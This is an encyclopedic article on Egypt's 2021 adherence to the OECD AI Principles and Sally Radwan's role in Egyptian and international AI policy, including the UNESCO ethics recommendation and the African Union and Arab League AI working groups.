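# Sally Radwan and Egypt's adherence to the OECD AI Principles

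## The OECD AI Principles, adherence, and Radwan's role in Egypt

In March 2021 Egypt adhered to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, although it is not one of the OECD's 38 mostly high-income member states. Golestan "Sally" Radwan was then the artificial intelligence (AI) adviser to Egypt's communications minister and represented the country in several international bodies working on AI policy. She is a computer engineer who came to government from the technology industry, and she has since become Chief Digital Officer of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

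### Drafting and content of the Recommendation

The OECD had been studying AI policy since 2016 when it began work on a standard. According to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its committee for digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to scope out a set of principles. The group had over 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then drafted a text based on the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. The OECD Council, meeting at the level of ministers, adopted it on 22 May. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), 42 countries took part in that first adoption.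 The OECD has fewer members than that even today, so the first adherents included non-members.

Most of the government delegates in the expert group came from member states, but the OECD's list of participants also includes delegates from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose AI ministry hosted one of the meetings. Employees of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI are listed too. No African government had a delegate, and neither Radwan nor anyone else from the Egyptian government is on the list.

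Egypt could also take part through the OECD's digital policy committee. Under the OECD's *Participation Plan* for the committee, Egypt has been a "Participant" since 2008, which lets a non-member attend meetings regularly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (2024) credits the country with contributing to the "final drafting" of the Recommendation. Most likely, Egyptian delegates commented on the draft in committee in early 2019, after the experts had finished. The review does not identify the delegates or the passages they influenced, so the size of the contribution is unknown.

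The Recommendation's ten provisions are together called the OECD AI Principles. The first five concern values and apply to everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI. The other five concern government policy. The table gives the 2019 headings, which were in force when Egypt adhered, with a paraphrase of the current text.

| Provision (2019 heading) | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI for the good of people and the planet, and to reduce inequality |
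| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Respect human rights, privacy, equality and labour rights, and keep humans able to oversee the system |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, explain its outputs where feasible, and give those it harms the means to challenge them |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Build systems that work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable risk |
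| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for how the system works, keep track of its data and decisions, and manage risk at every stage |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public funding for research and open datasets, and encourage private funding |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Widen access to data, computing power, connectivity and know-how |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Allow tests under controlled conditions, and adapt regulation so that trustworthy AI can move from research into use |
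| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach people the skills they need, and support workers whom AI displaces |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Work with other governments, developing countries included, on shared knowledge, technical standards and comparable statistics |

The Council has revised the text twice since Egypt adhered. The revision of 8 November 2023 changed only the definition of an AI system. The older definition, which Egypt copied into the *National AI Strategy* of its National Council for Artificial Intelligence, covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The new definition allows objectives to be implicit as well as explicit and adds "content" to the outputs, so it clearly covers generative AI. It also allows for systems that keep changing after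 their release.

The broader revision of 3 May 2024 added text on misinformation, on misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, on environmental sustainability, and on responsible conduct by businesses towards their suppliers and users. It included a recommendation that governments make their AI rules work together across borders. It also expanded the heading of provision 1.2 to name the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

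The main safety addition is in provision 1.4. Where AI systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", there should be mechanisms to override them, repair them or take them out of service safely. This matters because a developer can test a system thoroughly before release and still have no way to stop it afterwards. But the clause applies only "as appropriate", sets no threshold for undue harm, and does not specify who can switch a system off.

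### What adherence commits a state to

FIDH's *CSO Guide to OECD Accession*, a handbook for civil-society groups from an international human-rights federation, defines adherence as a legal process of aligning with OECD instruments, which a state can go through without becoming a member. OECD Decisions legally bind member states, but Recommendations do not legally bind any state, including those that adhere to them. A Recommendation represents "a political commitment", and the OECD expects that adherents "will do their best" to implement it.

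By adhering, Egypt undertook to promote and implement the five values-based principles and to carry the five policy recommendations into its national policies and its dealings with other countries, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. Much of the wording gives governments discretion. For instance, governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, so a government that considered it and decided against it would still comply with the letter of the text. The instrument sets no penalty for inaction and has no clause on complaints, suspension or expulsion.

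In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) argues that states implement its standards to a high degree because the standards rest on evidence and consensus and come with toolkits and periodic reviews. This is the OECD's assessment of its own work. The consensus argument is also more persuasive for member states, which had a vote in the Council, than for a country that joins two years later and accepts a text others have settled.

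Monitoring relies mostly on what governments report about themselves. Twice a year, a survey goes to national contact points in about 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's (2024) report to ministers on the Recommendation's first five years. The contact points enter their AI policies in a public database, including details such as a description, budget and target group. An entry is good evidence that a policy exists, but poor evidence that it changed how anyone builds or uses AI. Non-adherents also report this way, and about 170 of the 1,020 initiatives in the database in January 2024 came from jurisdictions other than the 46 adherents and the European Union.

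Besides the survey, the digital policy committee approved general reports on implementation in 2021 and 2023, and sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023 to prepare the report to the Council. Its next report to the Council is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones at least every ten years, which is slow for this technology. The detailed review of Egypt was part of a separate three-year cooperation programme that Egypt and the OECD agreed in October 2021, and did not result from adherence.

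The Recommendation's closing provisions cover adherence by non-members in a single sentence, which invites non-adherents to "take due account of, and adhere to" it. The text contains no application procedure, eligibility test or mention of who accepts a request, so nothing in it suggests that Egypt had to demonstrate anything about its laws or conduct before adhering. The OECD asks more of a country that wants to become an "Associate" of its digital policy committee, one step above Egypt's status as a Participant. Such a country must show sufficiently developed digital policies and adequate enforcement, and must adhere to a dozen other instruments besides the one on AI. The committee's plan, last updated in 2023, lists no Associates, whereas eight non-members had adhered to the AI Recommendation by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When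 Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number at ten.

It is not entirely clear whether a revision applies automatically to states that adhered earlier. The Recommendation has no clause on this. It refers to "Adherents" as a single group, whatever the date of their adherence, and the OECD still counted Egypt among them in December 2023, a month after the new definition took effect, without mentioning renewed consent. This suggests that revisions carry over. But the OECD's review of Egypt, published after the May 2024 revision, still assessed the country against the 2019 principles. Because the duty is one of best efforts, the answer makes little legal difference. It does affect what Egypt can fairly be said to have endorsed, since the Recommendation had no clause on overriding or decommissioning AI systems when Egypt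 adhered in March 2021.

### Egypt's AI institutions and first strategy

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) leads Egypt's AI policy. On 21 November 2019, six months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the Egyptian Cabinet approved the creation of a National Council for AI. The communications minister, who was Amr Talaat at the time, chairs the council, and its members include government bodies, private-sector representatives and independent experts. The council writes the national AI strategy and oversees its execution. It also reviews international protocols and agreements on AI, so an instrument like the OECD's falls within its remit.

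The first strategy has four pillars:

- AI for Government covers the automation of administrative procedures and the use of AI in official decisions, with a target of at least ten pilot projects a year.
- AI for Development covers AI in the wider economy, beginning with agriculture and water, health care, Arabic language processing, economic planning, and manufacturing and infrastructure.
- Capacity Building runs from general awareness campaigns through schools and universities to professional training.
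- International Activities commits Egypt to represent African and Arab positions abroad, to place experts in at least three international organisations active in responsible AI, and to carry out a country programme with the OECD.

The strategy includes "enablers" that support its pillars: governance, data, infrastructure and the "ecosystem" of companies, researchers and civil society. Under governance, the council planned ethical guidelines, which it launched in 2023 as the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI.

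The OECD's review of Egypt dates this strategy's launch to 2019, while Middle East AI News' *Egypt developing AI strategy in cooperation* dates the first national strategy to 2021. The two dates refer to different versions. The strategy's bibliography begins with a "first version" that MCIT and the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research produced together in 2019. The National Council's technical committee then built on that version, and the resulting text was published in 2021. This text cannot date from 2019, since it mentions the COVID pandemic and a data-protection law of early 2020, and includes a count of publications by Egyptian AI researchers up to November 2020.

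The published text of Egypt's strategy dates from the same period as the country's adherence to the OECD AI Principles, and in it Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence already refers to the country's "support" for them. Dating the strategy to 2019 would make it seem that Egypt had finished it well over a year before turning to the OECD.

### Radwan's career and time in office

Radwan studied computer engineering at Cairo University, and later took an MBA at London Business School and a master's degree in clinical engineering and healthcare technology management, also in London. According to her official UNEP biography, *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, she then held several executive positions over more than 17 years in the technology industry in Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with employers such as Novell, Avaya and NTT Data. The OECD's *Sally Radwan*,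 an older profile from her time at the ministry, also lists her closest work to applied AI, at the London start-up Babylon Health. There she led the AI product portfolio and a team of doctors, engineers, AI scientists and designers who worked on a mobile platform for medical diagnosis and chronic disease management. She therefore came to AI policy with experience of building and selling products, rather than from diplomacy or law.

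Neither biography dates her appointment as adviser, so it is unclear which events she could have taken part in. The OECD profile says she worked at Babylon Health "until recently", so she probably joined the ministry soon after leaving the company. The published strategy, which includes figures from November 2020, lists her as "Advisor to the Minister for AI". She still held the post when the Egyptian business publication EnterpriseAM interviewed her for an article that cites a March 2022 government report. By 2023 she had moved to UNEP. She was therefore an adviser by the time the strategy was published in 2021 and remained one until at least the spring of 2022.

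That period includes Egypt's adherence and the completion of the published strategy. It may not include the months when the OECD's experts and committee drafted the Recommendation, so Egypt's part in the final drafting is not evidence that Radwan took part. It is similarly unclear whether she worked on the strategy's first version, which the bibliography credits to two ministries without naming individuals.

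Her role in the published version is much better documented. UNEP credits her with leading the strategy's development and implementation, and EnterpriseAM writes that she "spearheaded" it. The strategy lists twelve main contributors, most of them academics, officials and people from business. Radwan is third, after the minister and a deputy minister, which is consistent with her having a leading role in a collective effort. UNEP also says she served as an expert and delegate for Egypt at the OECD, UNESCO, and the UN agencies for intellectual property and telecommunications, but gives no dates.

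## How Egypt adhered in 2021 and what being first meant

### The route from 2019 to 2021

A box in the OECD's 2024 review of Egypt gives the fullest chronology of the country's path to adherence. It lists Egypt's contribution to the final drafting of the Recommendation, its part in the "drafting and acceptance" of the G20's AI principles in June 2019, its adherence in 2021, and the country programme it signed with the OECD that October. The review's foreword dates the adherence to March but gives no day.

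The box cites no source. Elsewhere in the review, the OECD attributes a table of university AI faculties and a figure on training courses to information it collected from MCIT during a 2022 visit to Egypt. The list of Egypt's international activities probably came from the ministry too. The OECD was directly involved in the adherence and the country programme, so the source hardly matters for those. The two claims about 2019 need more caution because they concern what Egyptian delegates did in meetings, and a government has an obvious interest in describing that generously.

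Egyptian sources also describe Egypt's part in the drafting more broadly than the OECD does. Alaa El-Din, in *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI*, reported that the ministry had "participated in drafting" the text. The website Egypt Innovate, covering the launch of the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI in 2023, called Egypt's role "significant". No Egyptian sat on the expert group that prepared the principles, so the evidence supports nothing broader than the OECD's phrase, "final drafting".

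The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. Their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019) lists Egypt as a guest "on behalf of AU", meaning the African Union. Egypt held the union's presidency that year, and *G20 Osaka Summit*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it in that capacity among the guests at the leaders' meeting later in June. The ministers attached to their statement a set of non-binding AI principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", with the same five headings for the values. The G20 leaders then endorsed these principles.

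This makes it unlikely that Egypt drafted much of the G20 text. A guest can comment on a text and lobby for it, but the substance of this one came from a document the OECD had already settled, and the G20's members made the commitments. The ministers promised "special attention" to the inclusion of developing countries, but nothing ties that phrase to Egypt in particular. An African Union representative would presumably have welcomed it, but the OECD text already mentioned developing countries, and Senegal also attended as a guest, on behalf of the African development agency NEPAD.

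Egypt could have adhered at the outset. According to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*, six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) signed up in May 2019 alongside the OECD's 36 members at the time. Egypt adhered 22 months later. The OECD's review does not explain the wait. One possible reason is that Egypt had no national AI council until November 2019, and the council then spent much of the following year on the strategy.

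Egypt also translated the Recommendation into Arabic, as Alaa El-Din reported. The translation may have been more useful than Egypt's comments on the draft, since officials and developers in other Arab countries could use it whether or not their governments adhered.

The country programme followed seven months after the adherence, as a memorandum of understanding. The OECD describes it as recognition of Egypt's engagement in OECD bodies, which was among the highest in the Middle East and North Africa, and of its efforts to align with OECD standards. Adhering to the AI Recommendation was one such effort, but probably a minor one, as the programme covers far more than AI and grew out of a long-standing relationship.

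### Radwan's argument for joining the discussion

Radwan explained the thinking behind Egypt's AI policy in *Egypt's AI strategy is more about development than AI* (2021), an article for the OECD's AI website. She begins with the doubts Egyptian officials had when they first considered a strategy. They asked whether Egypt needed one, whether the country should be "more protectionist", and whether it had to accept every product of the large technology companies without question. They were concerned about employment, because many Egyptian industries still depend on large amounts of labour. Radwan does not say what a protectionist policy would have involved, but it could have meant limiting imports of AI products or deliberately slowing adoption.

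The officials concluded that embracing AI "wasn't optional". Radwan reports this conclusion with little argument, but the national strategy explains more of the economic reasoning. In it, Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would contribute around 7.5% to Egypt's GDP by 2030. The estimate put Egypt behind the Gulf states, but the council considered it conservative given the country's capabilities. The council also warned that countries without their own position on AI could fall behind technologically. The forecast is weak evidence of what AI would do for Egypt, but it shows what the government thought it would lose by holding back.

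In Radwan's account, AI was coming anyway, and Egypt wanted "to be part of the conversation from the beginning" rather than wait for others to impose it. The reasoning is that a country that will end up using foreign systems has an interest in the rules for those systems, and has a better chance of changing the rules before others agree on them.

This argument supports attending meetings more clearly than it supports adhering to the OECD's text, since Egypt could already attend as a Participant in the OECD's digital policy committee. The principles were also nearly two years old by March 2021, so adhering then did not put Egypt there "from the beginning" in the sense of choosing their content. The phrase fits UNESCO better, where governments were still negotiating a recommendation on AI ethics that year. At the OECD, the open question was how governments should apply the principles, and adherence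 gave Egypt a clearer reason to take part in that discussion.

Radwan wanted such a discussion most of all on employment. She describes three principles for Egypt's policy: AI should enhance human labour without replacing it, the best answer to lost jobs is a larger labour market, and some people cannot retrain and need other support. To apply the first, she wanted an impact assessment for every AI project. It would cover first whether AI was the best solution at all, then its likely effects, such as job losses, diverted revenue and new kinds of work.

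Radwan's one example of success is a large telecom operator that had automated an entire department's work. The company redesigned the employees' jobs and created a new function that used their skills, which avoided layoffs and raised revenue. She acknowledges that the case is exceptional. Egypt had no proven method for cases where retraining fails, she argues, so it needed to join international discussions on the future of work and new economic models.

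Radwan writes that Egypt could "in return" provide the perspective of a developing, Arab and African country. She mentions its proposals for working groups in the African Union and the Arab League as a way to present shared positions. The offer had some value to the OECD, because no Arab or African state had adhered before Egypt and none was a member of the organisation. It is unclear whether one government could speak for such different countries, and the working groups were partly meant to address that problem.

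Radwan also argues that international organisations should go beyond suggesting policies and help governments carry them out "on the ground". Egypt's country programme with the OECD can be read as a partial response, although its 2024 review of Egyptian AI policy, an assessment with recommendations, is still mostly advice.

### Investment and international standing

The government had commercial motives as well. According to the OECD, MCIT's approach to AI governance, which includes adhering to international principles such as the OECD's, aims to encourage domestic and foreign investment while Egypt's AI industry is still emerging. Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence likewise expected international cooperation to generate "more investment opportunities". The ministry's later charter was also meant partly to attract investment and improve Egypt's place in international rankings,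 according to Egypt Innovate, by signalling that the country was ready to follow responsible AI practices.

Adherence could plausibly help Egypt attract investment, because a foreign company that already follows the OECD AI Principles at home would find familiar expectations there. But the commitment is non-binding, so it gives investors no enforceable rights and little indication of how a court or regulator would treat a particular product. None of these sources gives an example of an investment that Egypt won because it had adhered.

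International standing was a separate motive. In the strategy's foreword, President Abdel Fattah Al-Sisi writes of strengthening Egypt's "leading role at the regional level" so that it becomes an active global player in AI. The adherence soon became part of that message. Alaa El-Din, in *Egypt's CIT Minister launches AI platform under National Council for Artificial Intelligence*, reported it among Egypt's international achievements, shortly after noting the country's rise from 111th to 56th place in an index of government AI readiness. That rise came between the 2019 and 2020 editions, so the adherence cannot have caused it.

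Adhering may also have been a step towards joining the OECD itself. Amwal Al Ghad's *OECD open to Egypt joining as first Arab, African country* reports that Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, has described Egypt as well placed to become the organisation's first Arab and African member. The report is based on a statement by Egypt's planning ministry about the country programme and wider reforms. It does not show that Egypt had membership in mind when it adhered to the AI Recommendation, but adopting OECD standards is an obvious way to prepare for membership.

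### Radwan's part in the adherence

Neither the OECD's review nor the Egyptian press reports cited here credit Radwan with deciding to adhere or negotiating the adherence. The review mentions her only as an interviewee and as the author of the 2021 article. Alaa El-Din's report on the drafting and adherence attributes Egypt's work to the ministry and does not name her. His report on the AI platform, which Egypt launched in early July 2021 (AI Singapore, 2021), quotes her only on the platform's contents and names nobody in its passage on the OECD.

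Her own article does not show that she had a role in the decision either. She must have written it around the time of the adherence, because she expects the Egyptian charter to appear in spring 2021. She writes that the charter will be "largely based on the OECD AI Principles" and refers to the principle on international cooperation, but she does not mention that Egypt had adhered or was about to.

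Her general authority that month is better documented. Mahmoud (2021), in *Egypt, Thales sign MoU to develop apps, build AI*, reported on 20 March that Radwan had signed an agreement on AI applications and training with the French technology company Thales. She signed for the ministry, with the minister, Amr Talaat, present. An adviser with that standing, who also represented Egypt at the OECD at some point, very likely had a say in whether the country should adhere to the AI Principles.

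Radwan was the minister's AI adviser when Egypt adhered, and she publicly defended the policy of international engagement that the adherence was part of. No more than that can fairly be said about her role, and it would be a mistake to call the adherence her decision. The National Council was responsible for reviewing international agreements on AI. The ministry also has an international relations division, which had a manager in charge of OECD matters at the time of the 2024 review, and such a division would normally handle the correspondence.

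### Was Egypt first?

The OECD calls Egypt the first Arab and African country to adhere, and Egyptian officials have often repeated the claim. None of the six non-members that signed in May 2019 is Arab or African. By December 2023, two of the six, Colombia and Costa Rica, had become OECD members, and the OECD's list of eight non-member adherents contained four newcomers: Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. The claim is correct unless another Arab or African state adhered and then withdrew, and there is no evidence of that.

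Egypt was the first African country to adhere, but it is uncertain whether it was still the only one when Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, more than four years later. By then, the number of non-member adherents had risen by two since December 2023, and the Saudi Gazette did not name the other newcomer. In February 2025, Talaat called Egypt the first African nation to adopt the principles, according to Business Today Egypt's *MCITMin affirms commitment to global AI governance* (2025), but that would be true whether or not another African country had followed.

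Egypt was the first Arab and African country to commit formally to the OECD's AI Principles, which is different from being the first to support their ideas or help shape them. Saudi Arabia and South Africa are full members of the G20, whose leaders endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019, so both governments had accepted much the same values 21 months before Egypt adhered. The United Arab Emirates had a delegate in the OECD's expert group and played a more visible part than Egypt in preparing the text, but it was not among the adherents in December 2023.

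There is little sign that other countries followed Egypt's example. Saudi Arabia had its own relationship with the OECD, and the two had launched an Arabic-language observatory on responsible AI before Saudi Arabia adhered. The Saudi Gazette's report on the adherence does not mention Egypt.

### Adherence without GPAI membership

Egypt entered the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) as an observer, as Alaa El-Din reported in the article on the drafting. Adherence to the OECD AI Principles did not make Egypt a member of GPAI, an intergovernmental group that began in June 2020 and joined forces with the OECD in July 2024. Egyptian experts also took part in GPAI working groups on responsible AI, data governance, and commercialisation and innovation, but an expert's participation does not give their government a seat.

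Egypt is not a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). In its 2026 account of the partnership, the OECD lists as members its own member states, the European Union, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of member countries to 46. Talaat attended a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris in February 2025, but so did a minister from Kazakhstan, which is not a member either.

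A country can adhere to the OECD AI Principles and still remain outside GPAI, because adherence is only one condition of membership. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*, a new member must also play a proactive role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and be accepted by a consensus of existing members. Egypt has adhered and, judging by its experts' earlier participation, could probably nominate suitable experts. The human rights condition leaves more room for disagreement, and under a consensus rule a single objection could keep a country out. But it is not clear that Egypt has ever applied, so its absence does not necessarily mean it was rejected.

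Saudi Arabia joined GPAI about eight months after adhering, whereas Egypt had still not joined almost five years after its own adherence. GPAI members take part in the OECD's joint work on AI on an equal footing with OECD members and can send ministers to the partnership's council. Egypt contributes to the OECD's working party on AI governance and belongs to its network of AI experts, but neither role makes it a GPAI member. Senegal, which had not adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023, has a formal place in the partnership that Egypt lacks.

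## Radwan's case for Arab and African influence on AI rules

Egypt accepted OECD principles that other governments had largely settled, but Radwan helped write the recommendation on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the agency's director-general appointed 24 specialists in March 2020 to draft it, and the group elected Radwan one of its four vice-chairs. The OECD lists this among Egypt's own activities, but UNESCO chose the members as independent experts, taking regional balance into account, so what Radwan argued there was not necessarily Egypt's position.

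### Drafting AI ethics at UNESCO

The experts worked online from late March to early May 2020. After a public consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments, they sent governments UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Radwan explained her thinking in *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that observed the process. The interview is undated, but she speaks of the negotiation between governments, which began in April 2021, as still to come.

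Radwan argued for the UNESCO text by saying that earlier ethical standards mostly represented particular countries, regions or companies, and that none represented all of humanity. That criticism also applies to the OECD AI Principles, although she does not name them and Egypt adhered to them at around the same time.

Radwan expected the negotiation to be the hardest part. In similar efforts at other organisations, she had seen governments start with a strong draft and "keep watering it down" until it meant very little. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), governments worked through more than 300 amendments between the two formal sessions. Some of these weakened the text. Governments stopped describing access to information as a right, and at Russia's request they added that states would apply the Recommendation voluntarily. But they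 refused to make the passage on open data subject to domestic law, and they kept the protection of whistle-blowers and the rule that AI systems should not have legal personality. The text that UNESCO (2021) adopted in November was therefore weaker than the draft in places, but it kept much more substance than Radwan had feared.

She also told the Rathenau Instituut that large multinationals impose AI products on countries like Egypt without assessing local needs, and often without training them on local data, so the results can be "just plain wrong and damaging". A model learns the patterns in its training data, so a diagnostic tool trained on European patients, for example, may misjudge people with different diseases, diets and medical records. Radwan does not name a product that failed in Egypt for this reason, so it is hard to judge how common the problem was. The African Union's *Continental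 Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) also warns of bias in systems whose data come mostly from developed countries.

Radwan and her fellow drafters responded by insisting on provisions about adapting products to local conditions and "sovereignty" over data and AI systems. She did not want to shut out foreign companies. Her example of a good project was one with Microsoft and the mapping company Esri to predict how much irrigation water each plot of Egyptian farmland needs. She said every project should bring together an Egyptian beneficiary, a technology partner and a local team that learns to build and run the system.

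### Finland, Egypt and the readiness assessment

To keep governments from shelving the Recommendation, the experts included a readiness assessment for working out which parts a country can implement. Radwan justified it by comparing Finland and Egypt. Finland has 5.5 million people, so training 1% of them in AI means training 55,000. In Egypt, 1% is about a million people, of whom "maybe 40%" cannot read and would first need to learn.

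The 40% figure is too high. CAPMAS's *24.1% Decrease of the illiteracy rate in Egypt over thirty years* (2021), a release from Egypt's statistics agency, puts illiteracy at 25.8% of people aged 10 and over in the 2017 census, down from 49.9% in 1986. The World Bank's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for Egypt*, which covers people aged 15 and over, implies an illiteracy rate of about 29% in 2017 and 21% in 2022. The rate in that series was last near 40% some time between 1996 and 2005, so Radwan's estimate was roughly two decades out of date. Using the census figure reduces the 400,000 to about 260,000.

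Even that overstates the obstacle, because illiteracy in Egypt is concentrated among older people. CAPMAS puts the illiteracy rate at 63.4% for people aged 60 and over but only about 7% for those aged 15 to 24, the most likely candidates for AI training. Population size also matters less than the comparison suggests, since a larger country has more teachers and taxpayers as well as more pupils. The relevant differences are in money per person and existing schooling.

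Radwan's broader point still holds after these corrections. The same promise is far harder for some governments to keep than for others, and a text that doesn't account for this gives poorer states a reason to refuse it or to sign without meaning to comply. With the assessment, a government can endorse the whole Recommendation while accepting that parts of it are not yet relevant. The weakness is that a government could postpone the inconvenient parts indefinitely by claiming it isn't ready. The assessment is also voluntary. According to UNESCO, governments specified during the negotiation that the agency would work only with "interested Member States". UNESCO later developed the assessment, and the African Union lists it among the aids available to African countries.

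### Local values and universal rights

Radwan's most contentious argument concerned harmonisation. She told the Rathenau Instituut that Egyptians had some fear of "too much standardisation" of values, because their society is fairly conservative and values family and religious tradition very highly. She gave medical examples: whether to continue treatment or move a patient to palliative care, whether to isolate patients from their families, and whether to end a life when no treatment is left. An AI system that recommends one of these courses relies on a judgement about what matters, which doctors in another country may have made.

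Human rights standards limit this argument, since one of their purposes is to protect people from the customs of their own society. In the UNESCO negotiation, Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", and Russia also wanted to remove a reference to "local customs and religious traditions". UNESCO reports that the other governments kept both as a delicate compromise. They also insisted that human rights law rank above ethical principles as a source of guidance. This preference extends beyond Europe. The African Union cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to make AI compatible with the African Charter and to treat human control over AI as a human rights principle.

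Radwan counted individual rights as part of what makes a system trustworthy. Her medical examples are easy to reconcile with those rights as long as the patient shares the family's values. She does not say which side should prevail in the difficult cases, where the patient does not share those values or a government invokes tradition against its own citizens.

The experts, with Radwan as a vice-chair, wrote that ethical standards and international law could help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". Governments removed the phrase, arguing that nobody had a mandate to harmonise such norms and that variety might lead to better ones. Radwan had feared both negotiation and harmonisation, but in this case negotiation removed the harmonising language. As one of 24 drafters, she cannot fairly be held to every phrase, and the same draft includes a warning that AI may disrupt local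 and regional values.

African thought also influenced the text in a way unconnected to Radwan or Egypt. The Recommendation's value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies draws on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. UNESCO explained this after the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph on this value came from.

### The African Union and Arab League working groups

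While UNESCO offered Radwan a personal seat, Egypt was trying to get African countries to work together on AI. At the Cairo ICT trade fair, Radwan said that Egypt had proposed an African working group the month before, Egypt Independent reported. She wanted a unified African position on data protection, AI ethics and training. The report is undated, but DataGuidance's *AU AI Working Group holds first session* (2019) dates the group's first session, in Cairo, to 3 and 4 December 2019, so Radwan was very probably already the minister's adviser by the end of that year.

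African communications ministers had asked for such a group when they met in Sharm El Sheikh in 2019. According to the African Union, the group was to study a common African stance on AI, a continent-wide training framework, and a think tank to recommend joint projects. These tasks closely match the objectives the OECD attributes to Egypt's proposal.

The group made slow progress. It next met online in February 2021, and later in person in Cairo. According to Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group*, the main product of the first two meetings was a Common Africa Position Paper on priority areas. In *Strategy as Governance*, an independent legal study of AI policy in Africa, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) write that little was heard of the group after February 2021 until May 2022, when it emerged that the African Union's development agency and a panel on emerging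 technologies were drafting a continental strategy. They could not establish whether this work was part of the process that began in Sharm El Sheikh. Fawzi reported in the Egyptian Gazette that the strategy's organisers expected to launch it in early 2023, but they did not launch it then.

After ministers approved an outline in November 2023, the African Union Commission drew up the strategy that the African Union did adopt, in July 2024. In it, the African Union traces the strategy back to the 2019 request and thanks 11 members of the working group by name, alongside officials from many other bodies. Radwan, by then at UNEP, is not among them.

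Egypt and the Commission describe the working group's role differently. Talaat, Egypt's communications minister, said his country led about 20 African states in crafting the strategy, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024) describes the group as one the Commission set up to support its own drafting, and does not mention Egypt. The evidence suggests that Egypt started the process and chaired a group that contributed to the strategy, but that the Commission controlled the writing.

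The strategy did serve the purpose Radwan had described in Cairo. Yilma and Wodajo argue that the African Union adopted it mainly to present a common position in the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. They quote Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, who told ministers that the strategy and a companion text would be "advocacy instruments". They regard this as a limitation, because few African governments have turned AI strategies into law.

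The Arab League group followed a similar path but is less well documented. The OECD's *Arab AI Working Group* (2025), a database entry supplied by Egypt's contact point, dates the group to 2019 and lists its aims as a common Arab strategy, regulatory frameworks that encourage AI, and guidance on using them. The group's meetings led to a first draft of the strategy. Middle East AI News' *Egypt proposes Arab AI Council to unify policies* (2025) reported that the League adopted a unified strategy in January 2025 at a ministerial session that Egypt hosted. It is unclear how much of the first draft survived.

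UNEP says that Radwan "championed and led" both groups. Her public advocacy supports the claim that she championed them, and as Egypt's adviser on AI she could well have led the early meetings. Both strategies were adopted after she left the Egyptian government.

### "A seat at the table"

Radwan made her fullest case for uniting the regions in Enterprise's *How the gov't plans to grow the AI sector* (March 2022). She argued that the global AI race was "very skewed", so African and Arab countries needed to combine their voices to influence the discussions that produce regulation. Countries that are not active players, she said, "don't get a seat at the table".

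This argument combines two ways a country can influence AI rules: building or buying a lot of AI, and voting with many other countries. Egypt had little influence of the first kind in 2022, so joining a bloc made sense, particularly at the UN, where each state has one vote. But the bloc's members have to agree on a position. Radwan had told the Rathenau Instituut that Arab and African countries were at similar stages of development and had much in common, but the College of Europe describes AI capabilities within the Arab region alone as highly uneven. A Gulf state that invests heavily in its own models has different interests from a country that will import nearly all of its AI.

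Radwan said that concerns in Egypt included jobs, large technology companies, security and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that develops beyond people's ability to handle it. The government chose a strategy for narrow AI, which finds patterns in data to make predictions, understand language or improve a particular process. Radwan said that AI tends to create more jobs than it destroys, although many workers would have to change occupation. She said of the fears in general, "The data proves otherwise", but cited no data. This was more confident than her OECD.AI article of the previous year, which called for impact assessments.

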